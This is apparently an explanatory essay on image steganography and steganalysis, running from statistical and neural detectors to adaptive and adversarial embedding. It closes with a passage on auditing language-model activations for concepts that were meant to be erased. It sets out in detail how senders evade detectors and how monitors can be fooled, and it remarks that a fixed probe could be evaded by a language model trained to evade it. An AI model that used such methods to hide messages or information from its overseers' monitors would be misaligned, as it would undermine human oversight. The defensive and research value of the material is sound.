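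The detector was vulnerable to cover-source mismatch. When Lyu and Farid trained it on JPEG files of quality 90 and tested it on files of quality 70, its false-alarm rate rose from 1.2% to 22.6%. When they trained it on quality 70 and tested it on quality 90, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.2% to 8.7% and the detection rate fell from 54% to 19%. Training a separate detector for each quality setting worked, provided that the auditor had training images at that setting.

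Detection was also weaker for least-significant-bit embedding in uncompressed images, at 72.3% for a full payload and 11.3% at 22% of capacity. Lyu and Farid suspect the reason is that changing one JPEG coefficient alters a whole block of 64 pixels, whereas changing a least significant bit alters only one pixel. The chi-square attack, which tests for the specific trace this embedding leaves, can detect a full payload more accurately with far less computation.

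### Moments of a transformed histogram

Other researchers took moments of the histogram's Fourier transform, which separates slow variation along the histogram from rapid variation. Least-significant-bit matching shows why this might work. At full payload, about half the pixels keep their value, a quarter rise by one and a quarter fall by one. Each count in the histogram therefore becomes about half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbouring count. Alternating counts of 1,000 and 600 would all become about 800, while a steadily rising series would hardly change. Embedding removes the rapid variation first, which lowers the average frequency in the transform.

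*A review on blind detection for image steganography* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2008) describes an early detector by Harmsen and Pearlman that uses this average as its feature. The detector was tested on only 24 photographs, with full payloads, so the results tell us little about how well it detects shorter messages. The review then compared six sets of features on seven embedding methods. Moments of this kind, calculated on wavelet subbands, were best in nearly every case, judged by how well a typical feature separated clean from stego images. However, another experiment covered by the review found that ordinary moments worked better for the errors of a linear predictor.

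### What moments leave out

Rearranging an image's pixels doesn't change the moments of its pixel values. The 2006 paper illustrates this problem with a photograph and a pattern of noise that have the same histogram. Similarly, the rows 10, 10, 10, 200, 200, 200 and 10, 200, 10, 200, 10, 200 have the same mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis, although the first contains a single edge and the second alternates throughout.

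A wavelet decomposition recovers some of this information, because its coefficients depend on differences between nearby pixels. But the moments of a subband don't depend on where its coefficients are. An edge usually produces a line of large coefficients, and the same values scattered at random would have the same moments. Lyu and Farid added the prediction errors for this reason. When they built a linear classifier by adding one feature at a time, starting with the most useful, the first feature was the variance of a prediction error. This suggests that predicting coefficients from their neighbours mattered at least as much as using higher moments.

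Even for a single variable, four moments do not determine the distribution. A variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each, has mean 0, variance 1, skewness 0 and kurtosis 3. A standard normal variable, which can take any real value, has the same four moments. Distributions that match only in their means can differ even more, which is how a concept can survive linear erasure from a model's activations.

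High powers are also sensitive to outliers. Adding one value of 10 to 1,000 values with a kurtosis of 4, like those in the earlier example, raises the kurtosis to about 11.6. A few unusual coefficients can therefore outweigh the slight, widespread disturbance from a short message.

More features do not necessarily make up for these losses. Lyu and Farid compared their 432 features with 23 that Jessica Fridrich had calculated directly from JPEG coefficients. Some of Fridrich's features describe how pairs of coefficients vary together. At a 1% false-alarm rate and 0.1 bits per non-zero coefficient, her linear classifier detected 99.1% of OutGuess images, while Lyu and Farid's nonlinear one detected 71.3%. At half that payload, hers detected 31.1% and theirs 53.8%. Lyu and Farid's features also did better on F5. The comparison is rough because the two detectors were tested on different images,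 but a small number of well-chosen statistics could compete with hundreds of general ones.

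## Detecting messages by counting how neighbouring values occur together

A hidden message can disturb the arrangement of an image's pixels without changing its histogram. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 11, and the sender raises the second pixel by one and lowers the fifth by one. The row becomes 10, 11, 10, 11, 10, 11. The histogram is the same, but the differences from one pixel to the next change from 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 to 1, −1, 1, −1, 1.

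Least-significant-bit matching makes many changes of this kind. It adds or subtracts one without regard to the neighbouring pixels, and each change shifts two adjacent differences in opposite directions. In a flat area, raising a single pixel by one turns the differences 0, 0 into 1, −1. Photographs also contain sensor noise, which starts out largely independent of the scene and of the noise in other pixels. Pevný, Bas and Fridrich (2010) explain in *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix* that the camera's processing, such as colour interpolation and denoising, makes the noise in neighbouring pixels dependent. Embedding adds noise that lacks this dependence, and an auditor can measure the difference.

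### From pixel values to 686 features

The most direct way to record how often values appear next to each other is a table called a co-occurrence matrix. For pairs of pixels with 256 grey levels, the table has 65,536 cells, and for triples it has almost 17 million. Many combinations, such as a black pixel beside a white one, rarely occur, so a single image gives poor estimates of how common they are. The counts also depend heavily on what the image shows.

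Differences avoid much of this trouble. They can take only 511 values, from −255 to 255, and most of them are close to zero. In about 10,700 photographs, Pevný and colleagues found that the spread of differences was nearly the same at every brightness level except the highest, so an auditor who ignores the pixel values and keeps only the differences loses little. Their features, known as SPAM after the initials of the paper's title, take four steps to calculate:

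1. Subtract each pixel from the next one along a row.
2. Restrict the differences to a range from −T to T. With T = 3 there are seven possible values.
3. For every two consecutive differences, estimate how often each possible third difference follows. If N counts how often a sequence occurs, the probability that u follows w and v is N(w, v, u) / N(w, v). There are 7³ = 343 of these probabilities.
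4. Do the same in all eight directions. Average the four horizontal and vertical tables into one and the four diagonal tables into another, which gives 2 × 343 = 686 features.

In the second row of the opening example, another difference follows the pair 1, −1 twice, and it is 1 both times. The estimated probability that 1 follows this pair is therefore 1. The first row never contains the pair, so the method sets the probability to 0.

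The third step treats the differences as a second-order Markov chain, in which each value depends directly only on the two before it. The averaging in the fourth step greatly reduces the number of features. It assumes that photographs have much the same statistics when mirrored or turned upside down. This is not quite true, since the sky is usually at the top, but the error matters little for differences between adjacent pixels.

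### How well SPAM detects least-significant-bit matching

Pevný and colleagues tested the features on messages of 0.25 and 0.5 bits per pixel, which change about 12.5% and 25% of the pixels. They used four collections of images: about 9,200 photographs from 23 digital cameras, JPEG-compressed copies of the same photographs, the 10,700 smaller photographs mentioned above, and 1,576 scans of film. They trained a nonlinear support vector machine on half of each collection and tested it on the other half, keeping each cover and its stego version in the same half. They measured the average error P_E.

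SPAM had the lowest error on every collection at both payloads. The next best method, which used moments of noise residuals in wavelet subbands, had about three times the error. Both sets of features were tested on the same images with the same kind of classifier, so the gap is good evidence that counting sequences of neighbouring differences captures information that moments miss.

Longer sequences helped more than a wider range of differences. A first-order model, which predicts each difference from only the one before it, has 162 features with T = 4 and 578 with T = 8. The T = 8 version did worse, perhaps because big differences are rare and their probabilities are hard to estimate. The second-order model with T = 3 beat both, although it has the most features of the three.

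Accuracy still depended on the source of the images. Film scans were the hardest because they are already noisy, and compressed photographs were the easiest because JPEG compression smooths away natural noise. When Pevný and colleagues trained a detector on three collections and tested it on the fourth, its accuracy fell considerably. A single detector trained on all four did much better, with error rates only about 4 percentage points above those of detectors trained for one collection. This is encouraging for an auditor who can collect examples from every likely source, but the detector could still lose accuracy on images from a source missing from its training data.

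The same 686 features also detected several programs that hide messages in JPEG coefficients. They were usually less accurate than features designed for JPEG files, but more accurate against YASS, a program built to evade detectors that use such JPEG features.

### Subtracting the predictable part of an image

Each difference in SPAM is a simple noise residual, in which the prediction for a pixel is just its neighbour's value. A pixel's two neighbours together often predict it better. Here is what happens in a smoothly brightening row when embedding raises the middle pixel by one:

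| | Clean row | Stego row |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 100, 103, 106, 109, 112 | 100, 103, 107, 109, 112 |
| Differences | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 4, 2, 3 |
| Noise residuals, predicting each inner pixel by the average of its two neighbours | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 |

The change is no larger in the last line than in the first, but it is easier to detect because the gradient, a rise of 12 grey levels in the first line, is gone. An auditor is looking for the message, so the picture counts as noise, and removing it improves the signal-to-noise ratio. Removing the picture also makes images easier to compare, since many different scenes produce similar noise residuals.

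Pevný and colleagues tried several more elaborate predictions, including a wavelet filter and an adaptive filter that uses a square of nine pixels, but none was consistently better than the plain difference. They suspected that averaging over more pixels distorts the trace of the message along with the picture. Also, no single prediction suits every part of a photograph. Next to a vertical edge, for example, the pixels above and below are a much better guide than those to the left and right.

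Methods that count neighbouring values need data whose parts have a meaningful order, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text. The order of the numbers in a language model's activation vector is arbitrary, so there is no clear justification for counting which values sit side by side.

### The spatial rich model

Senders soon had methods that disturbed these statistics much less. HUGO, released in 2010, is an adaptive method that chooses its changes to limit their effect on a very large set of statistics about pixel differences. Fridrich and Kodovský (2012) responded in *Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images* by making many different predictions and collecting counts from all of them. Their spatial rich model works as follows:

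1. High-pass filters, which suppress smooth content and keep fine detail, calculate many kinds of noise residuals. They differ in which neighbours they use and how they weight them. Some versions take the smallest or largest of the noise residuals in several directions at the same pixel, which no single weighted sum can do.
2. The program divides each noise residual by a fixed step, rounds it to a whole number and replaces anything above 2 with 2 and anything below −2 with −2.
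3. It counts how often each sequence of four neighbouring values occurs. With five possible values, there are 5⁴ = 625 sequences.
4. It merges sequences that should be equally common in clean images, and joins the resulting tables into one long list of features.

In the second stage, a step of 1 turns noise residuals of 2 and 4 both into 2. A step of 2 turns them into 1 and 2, which keeps them distinct but merges some smaller values. The model uses several step sizes because coarse steps suit busy textures and fine steps suit smooth areas.

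Merging equivalent sequences greatly reduces the number of features. For example, the sequence 0, 1, −1, 2 has the mirror image 2, −1, 1, 0. Reversing all the signs, as in a photographic negative, gives 0, −1, 1, −2, which has its own mirror image, −2, 1, −1, 0. Counting sequences related in these ways as one reduces an ordinary filter's table from 625 cells to 169.

*Universal distortion function for steganography in an arbitrary domain* (Holub, Fridrich and Denemark, 2014) describes the model as 39 submodels quantised with three different steps. *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis* (DDE Lab, 2011), a collection of programs from Fridrich's group at Binghamton University, lists 12,753 features for the version with a single step and 34,671 for the full model, about 50 times as many as SPAM.

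### Combining many simple classifiers

So many features were a problem for the classifiers of the time. Support vector machines already took hours to train on a few hundred features, and with more features than training images, a classifier can easily find patterns that exist only by chance. To address both problems, Kodovský and Fridrich (2011) proposed in *Steganalysis in high dimensions* training between about 30 and 150 simple linear classifiers, each on a different random selection of a few hundred to a few thousand features. Each classifier then votes on whether an image contains a hidden message.

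Voting works because the classifiers make different mistakes. If 51 classifiers were each right 60% of the time, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. Real classifiers gain less because they all process the same image, and a difficult image may cause most of them to be wrong. Drawing different features for each classifier keeps them from making the same mistakes too often.

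In a test with 48,600 features calculated from JPEG files, the ensemble took 30 minutes to train, while a nonlinear support vector machine took 7.5 hours. Full training of the support vector machine, including the search for good settings, would have taken more than a month. The ensemble's accuracy levelled off quickly as the number of classifiers grew, but it also depended on the number of features given to each one, which needed tuning.

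The ensemble's advantage is speed, which lets the auditor use far more features and training images. DDE Lab describes its accuracy as generally equal to or slightly better than that of a linear support vector machine, and possibly slightly worse than that of a nonlinear one when the boundary between clean and stego images is complicated. An early version with 14,580 features and 51 classifiers detected HUGO more accurately than a nonlinear support vector machine with 1,234 features. Most of that improvement probably came from the features, since the voting itself adds little accuracy.

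### Errors on HUGO and its successors

*Steganalysis via a Convolutional Neural Network using Large Convolution Filters*, a 2016 paper on neural network detectors, summarises earlier results for the rich model and the ensemble. At 0.4 bits per pixel, their average error was 13% on HUGO and 18% on WOW, a newer adaptive method. A later variant of the model, which accounts for where the sender probably made changes, reduced the error on WOW to 15%. At 0.1 bits per pixel, its error was 30%.

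Holub and colleagues tested the rich model against six methods of hiding messages, using BOSSbase, a standard collection of 10,000 greyscale photographs of 512 by 512 pixels. They trained each simple classifier on a random sample of images and estimated the error on the images left out. Least-significant-bit matching was easy to detect at every payload they tried. HUGO was harder to detect, and WOW and their own method, S-UNIWARD, were the hardest, with almost identical results. At 0.4 bits per pixel, the detector's average error on S-UNIWARD was 19.8%.

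An error of about 20% is far better than guessing, but it is little practical use if messages are rare. If 1 image in 1,000 contains a message, and the detector misses 20% of those images and wrongly flags 20% of the clean ones, only about 0.4% of the flagged images contain a message.

### Networks that learn their own filters

The filters in the rich model are small grids of weights chosen by hand. For instance, subtracting the average of a pixel's left and right neighbours from the pixel is the same as multiplying the three adjacent pixels by −½, 1 and −½ and adding the results. A convolutional neural network also slides small grids of weights across an image, but it learns the weights. During training, the program compares the network's classifications with the correct answers and repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The first layers come to contain filters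 that help to separate clean images from stego ones, and later layers combine their outputs to classify the image.

Both approaches also filter the image, limit or otherwise transform the results, and summarise them over the whole picture. Luo and colleagues credit Tan and a co-worker with noticing this similarity in 2014, when they built one of the first neural network detectors. That detector was only about as accurate as SPAM. In 2016 XuNet became the first network to outperform rich models.

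Early networks still relied heavily on hand-made filters. Many passed the image through a fixed high-pass filter first, because they learned more slowly without it. One design described in *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* joined three smaller networks, which began respectively with 16 filters sensitive to oriented textures, 16 linear filters from the rich model, and 14 minima and maxima of noise residuals. It was 2 to 5% better than XuNet at detecting several adaptive hiding methods.

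SRNet, which Mehdi Boroumand, Mo Chen and Jessica Fridrich introduced in *Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (2019), did without these aids. It learns all its filters from examples, and the same design works on both uncompressed images and JPEG files. Its first layers end up calculating noise residuals, although nobody specifies which ones. (The "residual" in the title refers to something else, namely shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, much as in a language model's residual stream.)

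The main change was to pooling, an operation that shrinks a network's intermediate results by combining neighbouring values. Pooling helps a network recognise objects, since a cat is still recognisable at lower resolution, but it can erase a hidden message. If embedding adds one to the value of one pixel in a block of four and subtracts one from another, the block's average does not change. SRNet therefore has no pooling in its first layers, so that they can detect the message before any averaging.

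### Comparing networks with rich models

The SRNet paper reported an accuracy of 89.77% on S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per pixel, and *Pytorch implementation of SRNet*, an unofficial version of the program, reached 89.43%. The corresponding average errors, 10.2% and 10.6%, are roughly half the rich model's 19.8%. This comparison is approximate because the results come from separate experiments with different training procedures.

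Networks also do better in stricter comparisons. *CIS-Net* (2019) compared a network designed to suppress the content of the cover image with the standard rich model and the variant that uses information about probable changes. It tested all three on WOW, S-UNIWARD and HILL, another adaptive method, at five payloads from 0.1 to 0.5 bits per pixel. The network clearly outperformed the standard model. It also outperformed the variant, even though it didn't have the extra information, but its lead over the variant shrank at smaller payloads. Information about probable changes therefore seems to matter more when the payload is small.

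A fair test also needs a different secret key for each stego image. If an experimenter reuses one key, the changes tend to fall in the same places in every image, and a network could learn those places instead of the statistical traces of embedding. It would then score well in the test but fail against a sender with another key. The instructions for the unofficial SRNet program therefore tell users to change the random seed for every image.

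Networks have continued to improve since SRNet, mostly in small steps. *Stegomalware* (2021), a survey, gives the following results at 0.2 bits per pixel, here converted to average errors where the survey reports accuracy:

| Detector | WOW | S-UNIWARD | HILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCA-TLU-CNN, an earlier network | 16.9% | 22.2% | 25.4% |
| SRNet | 16% | 20% | 23% |
| Network with a covariance layer | 15.7% | 20.0% | 22.9% |

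The covariance layer summarises how the outputs of different filters vary together, similar to the statistics in rich models. On WOW, where the survey compares the two under the same conditions, its error was only about 0.3 percentage points lower than SRNet's. *Deep Learning for Steganalysis of Diverse Data Types* (2023) describes many other detectors that build on SRNet. One of them, which gives more weight to the more informative parts of the network's intermediate results, improved accuracy by an average of 1.36%.

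Training on unrelated images first has helped more, at least for JPEG files. In the ALASKA II competition, entrants took networks that had already learned to recognise objects in ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and retrained them to detect hidden messages. Luo and colleagues report that these networks surpassed SRNet. Butora, Yousfi and Fridrich then used nearly 900,000 ImageNet pictures to train networks on steganalysis itself before adapting them to a particular task, which also improved detection considerably. Since 2022 researchers have also used transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

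Luo and colleagues report that by late 2024 the best detectors had average errors below 10% for most embedding methods at payloads above 0.4 bits per pixel. Detectors developed in 2025 and 2026 may do better. The 2024 figure is for BOSSbase and a similar image collection, BOWS2, on which experimenters know the embedding method and have plenty of matching covers for training. BOSSbase images are also scaled-down and cropped versions of larger photographs. Scaling down changes the relationships between neighbouring pixels that detectors depend on, so an auditor cannot assume the same error rate on ordinary photographs.

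## How embedding adapted to the detectors, and how detectors responded

Least-significant-bit matching treats every pixel alike, so many of its changes fall in clear sky or on blank walls, where detectors work best. Adaptive methods avoid such places. Most current ones follow a framework that Luo and colleagues say Fridrich and others introduced in 2007. The sender gives each pixel a distortion value, which is higher where a change would be easier to detect, and then embeds the payload with the lowest total distortion.

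### Giving every pixel a cost

Suppose that changing pixel i costs εᵢ and the sender changes it with probability πᵢ. The expected total cost is the sum of πᵢεᵢ over all pixels. A pixel that the sender never changes carries no information, and one that the sender changes half the time can carry one bit. In general, a pixel can carry

H(π) = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂ (1 − π)

bits. The sender wants the lowest expected cost at which these amounts add up to the length of the message. Wu and Wang (2025), in *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models*, give the solution for embedding that switches each pixel between two values:

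πᵢ = e^(−λεᵢ) / (1 + e^(−λεᵢ)).

The number λ is the same for the whole image, and the sender adjusts it until the payload fits.

The formula above comes from comparing how many bits each pixel adds per unit of cost. Raising a pixel's π slightly adds log₂((1 − π)/π) bits and ε of cost per unit of probability. If this ratio of bits to cost were higher for one pixel than for another, the sender could lower the total cost of the same message by shifting changes towards the first pixel. The ratio is therefore equal for all pixels at the optimum, and solving for π gives the formula.

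Here is an example with three pixels, one each from leaves, brickwork and clear sky, and λ = 0.69:

| Pixel | Cost of a change | e^(−λε) | Probability of a change | Bits carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 1 | 1/2 | 33% | 0.92 |
| Brickwork | 2 | 1/4 | 20% | 0.72 |
| Sky | 6 | 1/64 | 1.5% | 0.11 |

Together the pixels carry 1.75 bits with an expected distortion of 0.83. Changing each pixel with the same probability, 14%, would hide the same amount but raise the expected distortion to 1.26.

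A longer message requires a smaller λ. At λ = 0.22 the three pixels carry 2.69 bits, and the probability of changing the sky pixel is 21%. The payload is about 50% larger than before, but the sky pixel is more than 13 times as likely to change. Changes are mostly confined to busy areas when the payload is small, but as it grows, more of them fall in regions where detection is more reliable.

Most recent methods can either add or subtract one, so the direction of the change also carries information. If both changes cause the same distortion, 2e^(−λε) replaces e^(−λε) in both places in the formula.

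### Syndrome-trellis codes

The formula gives the best probability of changing each pixel but doesn't show how to embed a particular message. The recipient has only the stego image and cannot tell which pixels the sender changed. The sender therefore needs a code that lets the recipient extract the message without knowing the distortion assigned to each change.

A small code for the same three pixels shows how this can work. The recipient reads the first message bit by adding the last binary digits of the leaves and brickwork pixels and checking whether the sum is odd. The second bit comes from the brickwork and sky pixels in the same way. If only the second bit is wrong, the sender could correct it by changing the sky pixel, which adds 6 to the distortion. Changing the brickwork pixel would also correct it, and changing the leaves pixel as well would keep the first bit right. Those two changes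 together add only 3, so the sender makes them instead. The recipient does the same sums either way.

A real image offers too many combinations of changes to try them all. Syndrome-trellis codes, which Filler, Judas and Fridrich developed around 2010, make the search manageable by letting each pixel affect only a few consecutive message bits. A program goes through the pixels in order. For each possible combination of the message bits that later pixels can still affect, it keeps only the set of changes that has added the least distortion so far. This is the Viterbi algorithm, which engineers also use to correct transmission errors. Filler tested the codes on covers of a million pixels and got close to the lowest possible total distortion for several distributions of per-pixel distortion.

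With the coding problem largely solved, researchers could concentrate on choosing the penalty for changing each pixel. Many experiments skip the coding and change pixels at random with the optimal probabilities, so the detector error rates they report apply to a sender with a perfect code.

### HUGO and the BOSS contest

Pevný, Filler and Bas (2010) introduced HUGO, the first adaptive method in this framework, in *Using High-Dimensional Image Models to Perform Highly Undetectable Steganography*. They based the cost of each change on how far it would shift an extended set of the detectors' own statistics. This set had more than 10 million dimensions, compared with 686 for SPAM and 1,234 for a larger set that detectors used at the time. Changes to common combinations of neighbouring values had higher costs than changes to rare ones, which come from complex content, so preserving the statistics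 also moved the changes into complex parts of the image.

The designers used so many dimensions because, as with OutGuess, a detector can exploit whatever statistics the sender leaves unprotected.

HUGO was developed for the Break Our Steganographic System (BOSS) contest, which challenged other researchers to detect it. The BOSSbase image collection also comes from this contest. The test images came from a somewhat different source than the training images, so contestants faced cover-source mismatch. Some tried adding the test images to their training data, using denoising to estimate the original covers. Fridrich, Kodovský and colleagues (2011) described their attempt chronologically in *Breaking HUGO*.

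In January 2011, Kodovský and Fridrich argued that detectors would have to measure more and more statistics, as the sender did. Their ensemble and the later rich model detected HUGO more accurately than earlier detectors, with far fewer dimensions than HUGO's own model, because they measured other statistics, such as noise residuals computed by predicting each pixel from several neighbours at once.

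HUGO's designers anticipated the danger of an incomplete model, but even a model with 10 million dimensions did not remove it. Fridrich's publication list at Binghamton University includes a September 2011 paper called *On Dangers of Overtraining Steganography to an Incomplete Cover Model*.

### Moving changes into texture

WOW (2012) and S-UNIWARD (2014), both from Fridrich's group, are not designed to preserve a fixed list of statistics. WOW uses filters to predict each pixel along several directions. It assigns a high distortion to changing a pixel if at least one filter predicts it well, as happens along a clean edge, and a low distortion only if the predictions fail in every direction, as in foliage or gravel.

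S-UNIWARD is simpler. It adds up the relative changes that embedding causes in the outputs of such filters, so changing an output from 1 to 2 counts far more than changing one from 50 to 51. The same principle works for JPEG files.

At 0.4 bits per pixel, the rich model's average error was 13% on HUGO but 18% to 20% on these two methods. Adaptive methods also change few pixels. In an example from Luo and colleagues, S-UNIWARD altered 7.65% of the pixels to embed 0.4 bits per pixel, while least-significant-bit matching without a code would alter about 20%. HILL, introduced in 2014, smooths the embedding costs so that changes cluster more tightly in textured areas.

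Adding up the costs of individual pixel changes ignores how neighbouring changes interact. Raising two adjacent pixels by one each leaves the difference between them the same, but raising one and lowering the other by one changes it by two, and many detectors count these differences. Two methods from 2015, CMD and Synch, therefore encourage neighbouring pixels to change in the same direction. Luo and colleagues report that this made embedding even harder to detect.

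### Using the likely location of changes as evidence

If a sender calculates embedding costs with a public formula, the auditor can, under Kerckhoffs' principle, apply the same formula to the suspect image. The costs come out almost the same because embedding alters the image so little. By guessing the payload size, the auditor can then convert the costs into probabilities of change, which researchers call the selection channel.

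maxSRM, a version of the rich model that Denemark, Fridrich and colleagues presented in December 2014, uses these probabilities when it counts. The standard model adds 1 to a table for every group of four neighbouring noise residuals. maxSRM instead adds the highest of the four pixels' estimated probabilities of change. A group in the sky might add 0.01 and a group in the leaves 0.3, so smooth areas where the sender probably changed nothing no longer dominate the table. This is how the rich model's error on WOW came down to 15%.

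The sender can respond by making some changes in less obvious places. Denemark and Fridrich published a game-theoretic analysis of adaptive least-significant-bit matching in 2014. In a much simpler game that illustrates the idea, the sender makes one change, in either the leaves or the sky, and the auditor has time to examine only one. An auditor who looks in the right place has a 40% chance of finding the change in the leaves and an 80% chance in the sky.

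If the sender always uses the leaves, the auditor looks there and finds 40% of the changes. Using the leaves only two-thirds of the time cuts this to about 27%, wherever the auditor looks, and any other mix would let the auditor find more. The auditor should also examine the leaves two-thirds of the time, because the sender could exploit any other split. At this equilibrium, the sender prefers texture but doesn't use it exclusively. Finding the equilibrium for real photographs is much harder, because real detectors examine the whole image at once and nobody knows the exact chances of detection.

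### Embedding against a trained network

Neural network detectors gave senders a new target. A sender who has a copy of a network can calculate its gradient, which describes how the network's score for an image would respond to a small change in each pixel. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Natias*, describe a well-known method of this kind, ADV-EMB, which works as follows:

1. The sender trains a detector on stego images made with an existing method, such as S-UNIWARD.
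2. The sender embeds part of the message in randomly chosen pixels at the usual costs.
3. For each remaining pixel, the program checks the gradient. If raising the pixel would make the image look cleaner to the detector, raising it becomes cheaper and lowering it more expensive. If lowering it would help, the adjustment is the other way round.
4. The sender embeds the rest of the message at the new costs. If the detector still flags the image, the sender starts again with a larger share of adjustable pixels.

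In a test at 0.4 bits per pixel, SRNet, the network that the sender had targeted, classified about 94% of the resulting images as clean. Its overall accuracy fell to 48%, slightly worse than guessing, but three other networks were still 80% to 83% accurate.

Other methods intervene before or after embedding. SPS-ENH alters the cover first, so that the detector classifies the image as clean even once it contains the message. USGS produces several stego versions of an image, keeps those that deceive the detector, and chooses the one whose noise residuals are closest to the cover's. The table gives detection accuracy when the sender targets a network called CovNet, starting from S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per pixel:

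| Method | CovNet, the target | Three other networks | Rich model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPS-ENH | 45% | 67–70% | 75% |
| ADV-EMB | 48% | 76–79% | 69% |
| USGS | 49% | 69–70% | 69% |

The rich model detected SPS-ENH better than the newer networks did. Fan and colleagues explain that altering the cover can leave its own traces, which hand-crafted features may pick up. Their method, Natias, instead disrupts a network's middle-layer features, which other networks probably also rely on. Compared with ADV-EMB, Natias reduced the average accuracy of detectors it did not target by at most about 4 percentage points.

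The auditor's natural response is to retrain the detector. When Fan and colleagues trained CovNet on images made with SPS-ENH, its accuracy rose from 45% to 82%. For USGS, it rose from 49% to 82%. At 0.2 bits per pixel, retraining raised accuracy to only 71% for SPS-ENH and 68% for USGS.

The sender can then attack the retrained network, and a protocol called Min-Max repeats this exchange in rounds. In each round, the sender makes images that deceive the current detector, and the least detectable of these become training data for a better detector, which the sender attacks next. The rounds continue until the target network can no longer detect the images. Min-Max treats the contest as a game but doesn't guarantee that other detectors will miss the images. Fan and colleagues still list methods with a firmer basis in game theory as future research.

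A related approach trains a network to set the costs while a detector learns to spot the resulting changes. Luo and colleagues report that the first such system, ASDL-GAN, was less secure than S-UNIWARD, but that the best deep-learning methods have since overtaken those with hand-designed costs.

### Cost functions written by a language model

In December 2025, Wu and Wang reported the first cost functions designed by a language model. The model wrote each function as a short program, and the researchers kept the functions whose hidden messages were hardest to detect and asked the model to improve them. Wang, Yi and Wu (2026), in *Code-Level Cost Function Generation for Spatial Image Steganography*, improved on this by giving the model relevant passages from 228 papers on steganography, along with notes on what had worked earlier in the search. The model was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024,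 so newer models might well do better.

The search started from WOW, S-UNIWARD and HILL. Detectors that the researchers had already trained gave each new program a quick test. The researchers then trained a new SRNet specifically for each promising candidate, so these scores already allow for retraining by the auditor. The average errors on BOSSbase, with images reduced to 256 by 256 pixels, were:

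| Starting method | Original, 0.4 bits per pixel | Rewritten, 0.4 bits per pixel | Original, 0.1 bits per pixel | Rewritten, 0.1 bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOW | 10.5% | 14.2% | 26.4% | 31.9% |
| S-UNIWARD | 11.4% | 15.9% | 32.5% | 36.1% |
| HILL | 15.7% | 20.4% | 34.5% | 38.8% |

The original HILL measures texture with a single filter. The modified version also subtracts the median of the surrounding pixels from each pixel, multiplies the two results and takes the square root. The product is small if either result is small, so the method favors changing a pixel only where the filter and the median both predict it poorly. WOW applies the same principle to predictions in different directions.

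The improvement also held on BOWS2, an image collection not used in the search, where the rewritten functions raised the error by 6 to 10 percentage points at 0.4 bits per pixel. This check matters because a method can suit one collection too closely. Sedighi, Cogranne and Fridrich (2016), in *Toss that BOSSbase, Alice!*, tested WOW, S-UNIWARD, HILL and another method on two further versions of BOSSbase and found that the methods' ranking changed.

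SRNet guided the search and also produced the error rates in the table, so a detector with a different design might do better on these images, as the rich model did on SPS-ENH.

### Does publishing a statistic make it useless?

Senders can make a detection statistic stop working if they know what it is and can preserve it while still delivering the message. This also requires the auditor to keep relying on that statistic alone. It happened to the histogram after OutGuess, and ADV-EMB can do the same to a trained network's score.

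The last condition often fails because the auditor can later examine images already in circulation with new statistics or a retrained network, and the sender cannot recall them. A detector is most vulnerable if senders can get a copy and its owner never updates it. A fixed probe would have the same weakness if someone trained a language model to evade it.

Preserving a statistic can also strengthen other traces. OutGuess needed about 40% more changes to restore the histogram, and SPS-ENH altered the cover in ways the rich model could detect.

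Detectors recovered accuracy in different ways. Richer statistics probably helped most against HUGO, although the ensemble made them practical to use. Against WOW, the auditor reduced the error by using the sender's embedding formula to estimate where the changes were. New training data raised CovNet's accuracy against SPS-ENH and USGS by more than 30 percentage points, with no change to the network's design.

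However, it is hard to get better training data without knowing the method, because the auditor needs the sender's program, or something close to it, to make stego images for training. An auditor who doesn't know that the sender has switched to SPS-ENH has to rely on existing detectors, whose accuracy in the table above was at best 75%.

Trained detectors can also fail when nobody is trying to evade them. *Effect of Acquisition Noise Outliers on Steganalysis* (Kaziakhmedov, Fridrich and Bas, 2025) presents evidence that a few unusual pixels from the camera can make a trained detector raise a strong false alarm on a clean image. Retraining against a new embedding method may not correct this, so auditors also need to test the retrained detector on clean images.

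Senders have nevertheless made a lasting gain at small payloads. At 0.1 bits per pixel, an SRNet trained specifically on WOW, S-UNIWARD or HILL still has an average error of 26% to 34%, whereas least-significant-bit matching is easy to detect even at low payloads. The adaptive methods hide changes in parts of the image that are hard for any detector to predict, and publishing a detection statistic does not make those parts more predictable.

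## Checking activations for a concept that was meant to be removed

The simplest methods of concept erasure equalise one low-order statistic of a model's activations, much as OutGuess restored an image's histogram, and an auditor looks for information about the erased property in the statistics that remain. Nobody is trying to deceive the auditor here, so the original activations, the labels and the erasing program are usually available. An audit has four steps:

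1. Fit the eraser on one set of labelled activations and apply it to others.
2. Train fresh probes on some of the erased activations, starting with a linear probe and moving on to neural networks. A probe from before the erasure would only look for the concept where it used to be.
3. Test each probe on erased activations that neither it nor the eraser has seen, and compare its accuracy with the majority-class rate, the accuracy of always guessing the commonest answer. If the property is gender and 54% of a set of biographies describe people of one gender, a probe with 60% accuracy has an excess of 6 percentage points.
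4. Train probes for other properties before and after the erasure to find out what else it damaged.

The last step matters because an eraser that replaced every activation with zeros would pass the other three.

### Why equal means defeat linear probes

Training a linear probe involves choosing weights, and a constant to add to the weighted sum, that minimise the average loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. *LEACE* proves that if every class has the same mean activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss, and that the converse also holds. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction never exceeds the average of the losses, as is true of squared error and the usual logistic loss.

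One direction of the proof shows that if all classes have the same mean activation, then for every linear probe there is a constant guess that does at least as well. Suppose we replace the probe's predictions for all members of each class with their average. Because the loss is convex, this cannot increase the average loss (Jensen's inequality). Because the probe is linear, the average prediction for a class equals the prediction for the class's mean activation. Those means are all the same, so every class gets the same prediction, which is a constant guess.

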